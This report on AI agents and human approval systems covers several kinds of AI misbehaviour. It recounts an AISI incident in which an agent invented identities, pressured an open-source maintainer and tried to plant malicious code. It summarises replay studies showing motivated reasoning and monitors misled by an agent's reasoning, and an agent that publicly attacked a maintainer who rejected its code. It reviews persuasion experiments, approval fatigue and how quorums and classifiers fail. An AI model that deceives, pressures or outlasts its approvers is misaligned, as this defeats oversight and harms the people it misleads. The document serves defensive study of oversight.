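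In August, AISI could not say when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, or to what extent it believed the situation was fictional. If the agent thought the maintainer was a character in the exercise, its conduct would look more like a mistake about what the exercise allowed than a willingness to deceive real people.

### Replaying the scenario

On 23 October, AISI (2026) published a summary of experiments on that question, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report the full study in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They recreated the point just before the agent proposed its code and simulated everything after it, so the replays could not reach a real person.

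An agent on a long task periodically condenses its work into a summary and continues from there. The researchers edited this summary to include as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model carry on or asked it directly about the maintainer.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When it carried on with the task, it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions. The researchers counted preparing a harmful action against the maintainer as continuing the attack. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 samples.

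Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. They listed 15 clearly invalid arguments that models gave about whether the maintainer was real, and all 15 favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was a bot because the project's files were set up for an AI coding assistant, even though human developers commonly set up their projects this way.

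The replays make an honest misunderstanding a much weaker explanation, although Mythos 5 really was in a simulation this time and may sometimes have recognised it. Anthropic had already become more cautious about such explanations. In September, when assessing separate incidents in its own tests, it regretted making strong claims about what its models believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

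These results also suggest that an engineer who has doubts about a request may not be able to resolve them by asking the agent. Mythos 5 could describe an action as harmful in one conversation and take it in another, so even an accurate answer did not reliably predict what it would do. An AI reviewer may do no better than a person. Anthropic found that a monitor that read its models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident in its own tests, because the monitor concluded from the reasoning that the environment was simulated. A second AI model that held one of a company's approval seats could be misled in the same way if it saw the agent's reasoning.

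### Other models

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models on 100 simulated challenges to see how often each would try to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
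| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

*The GPT models are OpenAI's and the others Anthropic's.*

GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because the attack seemed too hard to carry out, so its rate of zero is less reassuring than it looks. The newer Anthropic models had low rates, but they often recognised that they were in a test of their alignment, meaning whether they behave as intended, while Mythos 5 raised the possibility in only 2% of runs. The researchers therefore cannot tell whether the newer models behave better or are better at spotting tests. GPT-6 Astra's rate is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs it wrote that the results it was getting were fabricated.

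Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) on the same day as AISI's study. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), the assessment calls the use of invented identities "a severe form of dishonesty". Constantin reports that newer models began the same attack far less often in Anthropic's replays too, though they may have recognised those as tests as well.

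### What is known about the refusal

AISI has not named the maintainer, who does not appear to have explained the refusal in public. The institute credits human judgement and caution about AI-generated code, but does not describe what exposed the agent. An outside review may add more. The October study says AISI was sharing the transcripts with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, but no findings seem to be public yet. Anthropic has a separate agreement with METR covering the incidents in Anthropic's own tests.

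A single refusal is very little evidence about how reliable reviewers are. Even if such a campaign fooled reviewers 90% of the time, one in ten would refuse, and this maintainer could have been one of them.

Refusing may not end the pressure either. Anthropic describes a case that happened outside testing, in which a maintainer of matplotlib, a library for drawing charts, rejected code from an autonomous agent. The agent then published a personal attack on the maintainer to force them to change their mind. A company could make this harder by telling its agent only that a request had failed, and not who had voted against it, but maintainers of public projects usually have to refuse publicly.

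### Invented supporters and the xz software

People appear to have used invented supporters against a maintainer before. In March 2024 Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, disclosed a backdoor (a hidden way in) in xz, a compression tool that most Linux systems include. Someone using the name Jia Tan had been contributing useful changes to xz since 2021. In 2022 several accounts with almost no other history complained on the project's mailing list about slow progress and urged its maintainer, Lasse Collin, to bring in somebody new. Collin had mentioned mental health problems and said that xz was an unpaid hobby. Jia Tan gradually became a second maintainer and later released the versions containing the backdoor. Many security researchers suspect that the complaining accounts were part of the same operation, but this is unproven.

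The xz campaign took more than two years, while all the unsanctioned activity at AISI took place within four days. An agent can write as several people at once without having to find accomplices. The xz campaign did succeed in placing its backdoor, however, and Freund found it only after investigating why logins on a test machine had become slightly slow.

Another difference is that Mythos 5 sought the maintainer's approval for one change, while the xz accounts pushed for a new approver. Being able to publish releases let Jia Tan ship the backdoor without Collin's consent. A quorum therefore needs protection against pressure to add members as well as pressure to approve requests. Ronin's separate governors are one form of that protection.

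### Why the number of supporters can mislead

A maintainer has some reason to listen to supporters, because independent opinions are evidence. Suppose a maintainer thinks a proposed change is equally likely to be sound or harmful, and three strangers then endorse it. If each stranger judges separately and is twice as likely to endorse a sound change as a harmful one, the odds that the change is sound rise from 1:1 to 8:1, or 89%. But if one agent runs all three accounts and would have posted the same endorsements either way, they provide no evidence, and the probability is still 50%.

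The reviewer sees the same three comments in both cases. Computer scientists call one party's use of many false identities a Sybil attack. John Douceur, who introduced the term in a 2002 paper, showed that such attacks are practically always possible unless a trusted authority verifies each party's identity. Asking for more supporters doesn't help, since an agent can create a tenth account about as easily as a third.

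### Enrolling approvers before there is a request

The company with the 2-of-5 quorum can act as that authority because it knows its own engineers. It fixes the list of five in advance, and the executor ignores approvals from anyone else. If any two staff accounts could approve a request, an agent able to create accounts could approve its own request without persuading anybody.

The executor can check that two approvals came from different keys, but not that different people hold them. Somebody has to establish that beforehand, for example by meeting each engineer, checking them against the staff records and watching them register a key.

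The list of approvers, like the engineers' laptops and logins, must be out of the agent's reach. Old accounts are also a risk. AISI's agents reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind, and an agent inside a company might find a former engineer's account. If that account is still on the list of approvers, the agent needs only one more approval.

Enrolment determines whose approval counts, but it does not protect the approvers' judgement. The identities that Mythos 5 invented could not accept code, but the agent used them to influence someone who could. The company's engineers might similarly receive a message from an invented contractor confirming that the new database works. They would need to treat it as part of the agent's own request until they had reached the sender through a channel the agent does not control, such as a phone number from the signed contract.

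The company should accept objections from more people than it accepts approvals from. In AISI's incident, a member of the public with no formal role in approving anything suspected that some code was malicious and opened it only in an isolated environment. The company could miss a warning of that kind if it ignored everyone outside its list of five. An agent could invent objectors too, but the engineers can check an objection without knowing who made it, and a false alarm about the database would usually take them a few hours to investigate.

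## Experiments on how far AI systems can sway human judgement

The maintainer's refusal of Mythos 5's code is a single case, but since 2025 several research groups have measured AI persuasion on thousands of people. Most were online volunteers discussing politics or answering quiz questions, which is quite different from approving a database deletion. A few smaller studies tested doctors, consultants and programmers as they judged an AI system's work.

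### Changing minds about politics

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these studies, with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, chatted with one of 19 models that tried to persuade them, and then rated it again. The chats lasted nine minutes on average. The most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved opinion by 11.8 points compared with a control group that had no such conversation. In a follow-up on an earlier GPT-4o experiment, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month.

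In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and 19 professional canvassers, and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a neutral chat, and AI models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 moved it 4.6 points further. The models beat the canvassers by 5.9 points. The 6,923 people they tried to persuade did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

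The effect extended to donating money, at least in small amounts. After talking to Claude Opus 4.6, people gave 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity than a control group did, while the canvassers raised donations by 7 pence.

Most of the effect on opinion faded. Among participants the researchers contacted again after five to ten months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This fading does little to protect a quorum, because an approver has to agree only once, and a 48-hour timelock is probably too short for the persuasion to wear off.

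Earlier comparisons of AI and human persuaders were less consistent. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that the models were more persuasive in some studies and people in others, and that context explained much of the difference between studies.

### Wrong answers with money at stake

An approver judges whether a request is sound, which is more like answering a factual question than holding a political opinion. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid 888 people for correct answers to a ten-question quiz with two options per question. Some worked alone, some chatted with a human persuader who earned money for succeeding, and some chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On each question, the persuader had to argue for either the right or the wrong answer, chosen at random.

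People working alone got 70.2% right. Accuracy fell to 62.4% when a human argued for the wrong answer, and to 55.1%, not much better than guessing, when Claude did. A second model, DeepSeek v3, was no more persuasive than the humans overall, but like Claude, it was better than they were at arguing for wrong answers.

The results for individuals understate how much persuasion could affect a quorum. The table assumes that approvers err as often as these quiz takers did, and independently of each other.

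| Who argues for the wrong answer | One approver | 2-of-5 | 5-of-9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 30% | 47% | 9.6% |
| A paid human | 38% | 62% | 22% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45% | 74% | 38% |

*Chance of a wrongful approval.*

Claude makes a single approver 1.5 times as likely to err, but the 5-of-9 quorum about four times as likely to fail. Engineers who know their own systems would probably have a much lower error rate to begin with, but the pattern would be similar.

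### Telling a model to manipulate

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind experiment on manipulation, meaning influence that bypasses a person's reasoning. The 10,101 participants, in the UK, the US and India, made choices about public policy, investments or health supplements. A control group read information cards that favoured one option. The others had at least five exchanges with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of promoting one option. The researchers told one version of the model to use tactics such as appeals to fear, guilt or false urgency. They gave the other version the same goal without those tactics and told it not to deceive.

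On public policy, manipulative tactics appeared in 30.3% of the first version's responses and 8.8% of the second's. Both versions influenced people more than the cards did on most measures, with no significant difference between the two. A filter that looked for manipulative phrases in an agent's messages would therefore be a poor way to tell whether the agent was swaying its approvers.

The results varied with the subject and the country. On health, the version without manipulative instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening a view people already held, while the manipulative version changed more minds. Results in India usually differed from those in the UK and the US. The study measured beliefs and choices straight after the conversation, so it does not show how long the effects last.

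### What makes a model persuasive

The number of factual claims seems to matter most. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, telling a model to supply facts and evidence raised its persuasive effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, more than storytelling or appeals to moral values did. In the 2026 study, the models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to the debaters' message length and typing speed, that number fell to about 12, and the models did no better than debaters who had trained against them.

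Further training also makes models more persuasive. The 2025 study trained a second model to predict which of at least a dozen draft replies would be the most persuasive. Choosing replies this way increased persuasion by 2.3 points for open models and about 0.6 for commercial ones. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points, apparently because OpenAI had trained them differently.

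Tailoring arguments to the individual added only 0.4 points. Hiding the approvers' identities from an agent might therefore achieve little. But the models in that experiment were given at most a person's opinions and some demographic details, whereas an agent that has worked with an engineer for a year may have learned which arguments that engineer accepts.

Accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, 62% of its claims were rated accurate in fact-checking, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive set-ups, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%. Telling a model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive, so the false claims were probably a by-product of making so many claims. An agent that tries to be as persuasive as possible could therefore mislead its approvers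 without intending to lie.

People were also bad at noticing false claims. In the 2026 study, listeners' sense that they had heard something made up had almost no correlation with the share of the persuader's claims that were false. An engineer can check claims about a database, but checking 37 of them at five minutes each would take about three hours.

### Training on approval

An AI system may learn to make its work look better than it is, because developers commonly train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards answers like those they rated highly. If the raters cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one, the model can raise its score by being convincing.

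The best-known evidence that AI systems can sway human judgement has not held up well. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave evaluators limited time to judge answers to reading questions and programming tasks. After RLHF, the models' work was no more accurate, but the rate at which evaluators accepted wrong work rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programming tasks. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model only for correct work, correctness rose, while human approval rose slightly or fell.

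In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs in the original code that made the training unrealistic and let a model easily exploit flaws in the scoring. They corrected one of the experiments, reran it and found no support for the original claim. They still do not dispute that training on human feedback gives a model an incentive to mislead.

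*Machine Bullshit* (2025) offers some separate support, finding that RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect rating to more than 80%. On a marketplace benchmark, RLHF also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements. These results describe what the models write and do not show that reviewers approve more bad work as a result.

### People who review AI work

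Reviewers can make mistakes even when the AI is not trying to persuade them. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) tested 86 Python programmers on AI-written assertions, which are statements of what a piece of code should do. The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. Explanations gave no overall benefit, and poor explanations made the programmers less accurate and more confident.

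Doctors did better, but flawed AI advice still misled them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of AI training. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the recommendations. That group's diagnostic score was 14 percentage points lower than the other group's after adjustment. The gap was presumably larger on the three cases with flawed recommendations, because the score covers all six.

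Neither study let the AI respond to doubts, but one described in Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* did. In it, 72 employees of Boston Consulting Group used GPT-4 to choose which of a company's clothing brands to invest in. When they questioned its recommendation, GPT-4 produced more supporting statistics. When they pressed further, it apologised and flattered them but kept to its conclusion. Stephen Downes objects that GPT-4 dates from 2023 and that the business case may not have had a correct answer. Both points are fair, and the study is better evidence of how a model may react to a challenge than of how often professionals give in.

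### From volunteers to approvers

Approvers are probably harder to sway than the people in these experiments. A volunteer loses nothing by changing an opinion about immigration, whereas an engineer who approves the wrong deletion may have to explain it to the whole company. The engineer can also check the database. Knowing more about the subject may also help a little. In the 2026 study of debaters, the AI models' lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less.

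The experiments mostly lasted minutes, while an agent may work with its approvers for months. Long contact seems to make people more careful only if they find out when the AI was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss five reasoning questions with an assistant, for up to five minutes each. Some assistants always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the reliable assistant 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, they followed the unreliable assistant 48% of the time and the reliable one 38%.

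Trust was high from the start and fell only when people saw evidence of errors. Liu and colleagues similarly found that Claude's influence declined by about one point per question, and that people who had confidently rejected one of its wrong answers followed it less afterwards. Approvers get no such warning from an agent that is honest until the one request that matters.

Experience only partly protects people from being misled by AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Less experienced radiologists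 rated only about 20% correctly when the suggestion was wrong. All the radiologists saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment can't show how much those suggestions added to their trust.

The company with the database could supply some of the missing feedback by having someone investigate a sample of past requests and tell the engineers which of the agent's claims were false. The findings would come too late to prevent an irreversible deletion that the engineers had already approved, but they could reduce misplaced trust before the next one.

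None of these experiments tested an AI system against several people who had to decide together. Discussion might help, because one engineer who spots a false claim can tell the others. But it could also spread the agent's argument to colleagues who had never spoken to it.

### Limiting what the agent can tell its approvers

The consulting study's researchers advise people to check an AI's claims outside the chat and to ask it for neutral answers instead of confident ones. They also recommend "judge agents", separate AI systems that criticise the first one's output. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a version of this with 72 doctors. Half saw ChatGPT's recommendations along with its general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other models. Their diagnostic scores were 7.6 percentage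 points higher than those of doctors who saw only the recommendations.

In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment with 348 people, participants made better decisions with a small panel of AI advisers than with a single one, but larger panels brought no additional benefit.

Another approach is to replace the conversation with a fixed form. *Software Delegation Contracts* (2026) tested standard report templates for coding agents and, in four trial runs, added a bundle of evidence. The bundles received perfect scores, but the reviewers were AI models, so the result is weak evidence about human reviewers.

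The political experiments give a rough idea of what such limits could achieve. In the 2025 study, a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, so the message alone had about two thirds of the conversation's effect. In the 2026 study, limiting the length and speed of the models' messages left about 70% of the effect. Restrictions on the channel would therefore weaken a persuasive agent but not make it harmless.

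The main objection is that approvers need to ask questions. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that code review has traditionally relied on an author who understands a change and can explain it. An engineer who isn't allowed to ask why the agent wants to delete a database might refuse a sound request or approve one without understanding it. The quiz experiment supports this objection, because accuracy rose from 70.2% to 82.4% when Claude argued for the right answer.

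Whether conversation is worth the risk depends on how often the agent is wrong and how much harm a wrongful approval does. Suppose that talking to the agent produces 12.2 more correct decisions per hundred sound requests and 15.1 more wrongful approvals per hundred harmful ones, as in the quiz. If a share h of requests is harmful, and a wrongful approval costs L times as much as a wrongful refusal, conversation does more harm than good when

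h × 15.1 × L > (1 − h) × 12.2.

If wrongly approving a request is as bad as wrongly rejecting one, conversation helps unless more than about 45% of requests are harmful. If a wrongful approval is 100 times as bad, conversation does net harm when more than 0.8% of requests are harmful. Free conversation may therefore be sensible for routine changes and a mistake for irreversible ones.

An agent's reaction to a challenge is weak evidence of whether its original answer was right. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), asking "Are you sure?" made models change between 4% and 11% of their answers, although the question contains no new information. GPT-4 made the opposite mistake with the consultants by defending its recommendation when they challenged it.

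Engineers can still ask questions if somebody other than the agent answers them. The 239 software practitioners surveyed for *Plausible Is Not Enough* valued a clear statement of who was responsible for an AI-written change. When deciding whether to approve one, they gave more weight to independent reasoning than to tests or explanations. The company could make one engineer, who is not among the five approvers, responsible for each deletion request. That engineer would use the database's own records to answer questions about the request. This takes up an engineer's time, and it fails if that engineer just forwards the questions to the agent.

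## Approval prompts in coding agents: how often reviewers catch a dangerous command

An agent doesn't need to persuade approvers who don't check its requests. Coding agents, which write software and run commands on a programmer's computer, provide direct evidence on how often people examine what they approve. Before a risky step, such an agent typically shows the user a permission prompt with the proposed command, which the user allows or refuses. The user is a quorum of one, and some users answer dozens or hundreds of these prompts a day.

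### One dangerous command among harmless ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which a research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study. They knew that the session was an evaluation, but not what it measured. Partway through, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text of the prompt changed, so approving it did no harm. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. An automated classifier, an AI model that allows or blocks each command, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

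The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the two rates come from different people, and those with long sessions may have differed from the rest in other ways. Approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading prompts after seeing many of them, is still the most natural explanation for the drop. But it cannot explain why about five in six testers approved the command even early in a session.

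Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result, since it sells Claude Code, the coding agent in the study, and published the study to explain why it was replacing permission prompts with the classifier as the default. The article describes the planted commands only as clearly dangerous, so outsiders cannot judge how easy they were to spot. The testers also weren't risking their own code. An engineer whose customer database could be deleted has much more reason to read the prompt, so 13.6% is probably too pessimistic for a rare and obviously serious request.

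Anthropic's usage data also support the experiment's finding, but less strongly. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, which alone doesn't show carelessness because most commands are harmless. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, which is more informative. They probably reject many plans for being clumsy rather than dangerous, so this rate shows that they engage with plans but doesn't show that they catch threats. Many users also avoid the prompts altogether, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks.

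Anthropic also used an AI model to grade real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode, which uses the classifier. But users choose their own mode and may choose differently for different kinds of work.

### Reviewers who refused more often

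People did considerably better in an experiment that did not involve Anthropic. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, registered the main analyses in advance and asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages.

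One group decided on every action. In a second group, an AI model let some actions through and passed the rest, including all seven overreaching ones, to the participant. A third group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

| Group | Overreaching actions shown to participants | Share approved |
|---|---|---|
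| Decided on every action | 238 | 40.3% |
| AI model filtered the actions | 308 | 46.1% |
| Wrote their own rules | 199 | 66.8% |

The people who had written rules approved the most, although they saw fewer prompts than the first group. Their rules settled few decisions in advance, because 114 of the 140 were set to "ask". The 66.8% overstates the difference somewhat, since anyone who chose "never" for an action did not see the prompt. Of all their overreaching actions, including those the rules allowed or blocked automatically, 60% went ahead. Yan also assigned some late recruits only to this group, so the comparison is not fully randomised.

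The first group refused about 60% of overreaching actions, over four times the rate of Anthropic's testers, but under much easier conditions. Prompts described each action in plain language, sessions were short, and more than a third of the actions were overreaching, which regularly reminded participants that the assistant might overstep. Some of the overreaching actions were also mild enough that a participant might have welcomed them. But 12 of the 34 people in this group approved the unrequested, permanent deletion of an old work timesheet.

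### Prompts that do not show the effect

Some users could not have judged the request even if they had read it. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, examined 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. The user's review was a factor in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt did not make the command's effect clear; some reports fell into both groups. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains, so the user is signing blind, much as Bybit's signers did. The reports cannot show how often review fails, because people rarely file a report when nothing goes wrong.

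For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests," one interviewee said. These answers are self-reported, and Anthropic's experiment suggests they may overstate how careful people are. However, 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

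After another interviewee refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and continued with a different approach. The interviewee could not tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let users rule out a whole approach as well as a single action. An approval quorum needs the same option. Otherwise, engineers who refuse a request to delete a database may receive a slightly different request to delete it the next day.

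### The arithmetic of an inattentive quorum

The calculation for Bybit's signers applies here too. If each reviewer independently refuses a dangerous request with probability r, and all three reviewers in a group must approve it, the group blocks the request with probability 1 − (1 − r)³. With r at 13.6%, the group blocks 35.5% of dangerous requests.

If any two of the three can approve it, blocking takes two refusals:

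B = 3r²(1 − r) + r³ ≈ 5.0%

This quorum is worse than a single reviewer because two of the three reviewers must notice the danger to block a request. When reviewers rarely notice danger, two seldom notice it in the same request. If only one does, the other two outvote that reviewer.

Two-of-three approval improves on a single reviewer only if each reviewer catches more than half of the dangerous requests, because B > r simplifies to (2r − 1)(r − 1) < 0, which holds only when r is between 50% and 100%. Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, is the general form of this result. It shows that majorities are more reliable than their members when the members are usually right and less reliable when they are usually wrong.

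| Reviewers | One reviewer | All three must approve | Any two of three | Any two of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 14% | 0.7% | 0.003% |
| All of Anthropic's testers | 14% | 35% | 5.0% | 0.15% |
| Anthropic's testers early in a session | 17% | 43% | 7.7% | 0.36% |
| Yan's participants who decided on every action | 60% | 93% | 64% | 33% |

*Chance that the group blocks a dangerous or overreaching request.*

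The 2-of-5 quorum over the database performs worst in every row. It blocks a request only if at least four of the five engineers refuse. With reviewers like Anthropic's testers, it would block about one in 660 dangerous requests. Even with reviewers as alert as Yan's, it would let two out of three through.

As with Bybit's signers, the block rate depends heavily on whether a refusal stops the request or only counts as a missing approval. If the company sent each request to two of the five engineers and let either of them stop it, reviewers like Anthropic's testers would block 25% of dangerous requests. That rate is still poor, but it is about 170 times the rate under the ordinary 2-of-5 rule, and it takes less of the engineers' time.

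Adding more reviewers is an inefficient way to make up for inattention. Matching the classifier's 89% would require unanimous approval from about 15 such testers. If each tester also refused 3% of harmless requests, roughly the share of all prompts that Claude Code users reject, the group would block 37% of harmless requests.

All these figures assume that reviewers err independently, which is as optimistic here as it was for Bybit's signers.

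### Fewer and weightier requests

Approval fatigue can make it safer to ask a reviewer about fewer actions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for a certain number of requests and then gets steadily worse. With a capacity of 25 requests, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when the reviewer was sent all 125 proposed actions, compared with 42% when the reviewer was sent only the riskiest 64% and the rest ran without review.

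Turan assumed the fatigue instead of measuring it in people, so the simulation illustrates the mechanism but does not establish the best rate. In the same model, an agent could exhaust its reviewer with harmless requests before making a harmful one. The fall from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers makes that a reasonable worry. Limiting how many requests an agent can make each day would help, and so would keeping routine prompts away from the people who approve database deletions.

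Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even at the start, so asking less often is not enough. A request to approve a dangerous command also has to look different from routine ones and make clear what is at stake. Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts should show whether an action can be undone, and that irreversible actions should carry a stronger warning or need extra confirmation.

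Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that removes the need for most prompts by holding the agent's changes in a separate area, where the user reviews them together before they take effect. It still asks before the agent reads sensitive files, because a leak can't be undone. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage themselves. In the other three, the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions.

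YoloFS covers files on the user's own machine, not a company's production database. The company could still apply the principle by disconnecting the old database for two weeks before deleting it. If a forgotten program needed it, the engineers would find out while the data still existed. The approvers could then base their decision on what happened during those two weeks instead of on a prediction.

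Reviewing a plan also replaces many small decisions with one larger one, and the 39% rejection rate suggests that people take it more seriously. But the agent may not follow the plan once it is approved. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do. Approving a plan is therefore safe only if the executor compares each later action with the plan and stops anything outside it. The company would still want a separate approval of the exact command for an irreversible step such as the deletion.

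### Planted tests and rotation

A log of approvals does not show whether anyone read the requests. Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors among an agent's outputs to see whether the reviewer catches them. Missed errors could then trigger a break, a change of reviewer or retraining. Anthropic's experiment in effect gave each person one such test.

A few planted requests can distinguish very good reviewers from very poor ones. Suppose the company plants five dangerous requests and expects each engineer to catch at least three. An engineer who catches 90% of dangerous requests would fail this test 0.9% of the time, while one who catches 13.6% would pass it 2.0% of the time. Distinguishing a reviewer who catches 90% from one who catches 80% would take many more planted requests.

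Testing reviewers with planted requests suits frequent decisions better than rare ones. If the agent proposes only four database deletions a year, five planted requests would outnumber the real ones, and the engineers might start assuming that any alarming request is a test. The planted requests also have to resemble the failures that matter. An engineer who catches every misspelled database name may still accept a false claim that a newer copy exists. The executor must be unable to carry out a planted request, however many people approve it.

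Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure without reviewing any better. An engineer who knows that missed tests count in performance reviews could refuse more requests, so the company would need to track wrongful refusals too.

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks. Anthropic's results fit the idea that shorter review sessions help, but the experiment did not test whether a break restores attention. Rotating approvers can also bring in a newcomer who may not know which database is live. Mitchell and colleagues therefore also recommend regular practice at the underlying work without AI, and choosing reviewers who know the subject and gain nothing from the approval. They drew these measures from research on automation and human attention, and did not test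 the combination on people supervising agents.

### Giving an automated checker a veto

If a classifier catches 89% of dangerous commands and people catch 13.6%, a company might want the classifier in its quorum. How much it adds depends on whether it can block a request alone. With two reviewers like Anthropic's testers and one classifier, all independent, a rule that lets any two of the three approve a request would block only 23% of dangerous requests, because the two people would usually outvote the classifier. Requiring both people to approve and giving the classifier a veto would raise that to 92%.

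Anthropic's data allow a partial check on the assumption that reviewers' errors are independent. The classifier stopped 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers stopped six that the classifier had allowed. It follows that both missed 110, compared with about 100 if their errors had been unrelated. Testers caught 15% of the commands the classifier caught, but only 5% of those it missed. The two tended to miss the same commands even though a person and a classifier are very different reviewers. Adding one tester to the classifier raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to only 89.6%.

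The 89% figure does not apply to every kind of request. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the automated checkers in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on routine operations work, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. They counted an action as out of scope if it affected something the user was not entitled to change.

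| Checker | Out-of-scope actions approved | With the limits stated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 54% | 8% |
| Codex | 93% | 20–26% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% |

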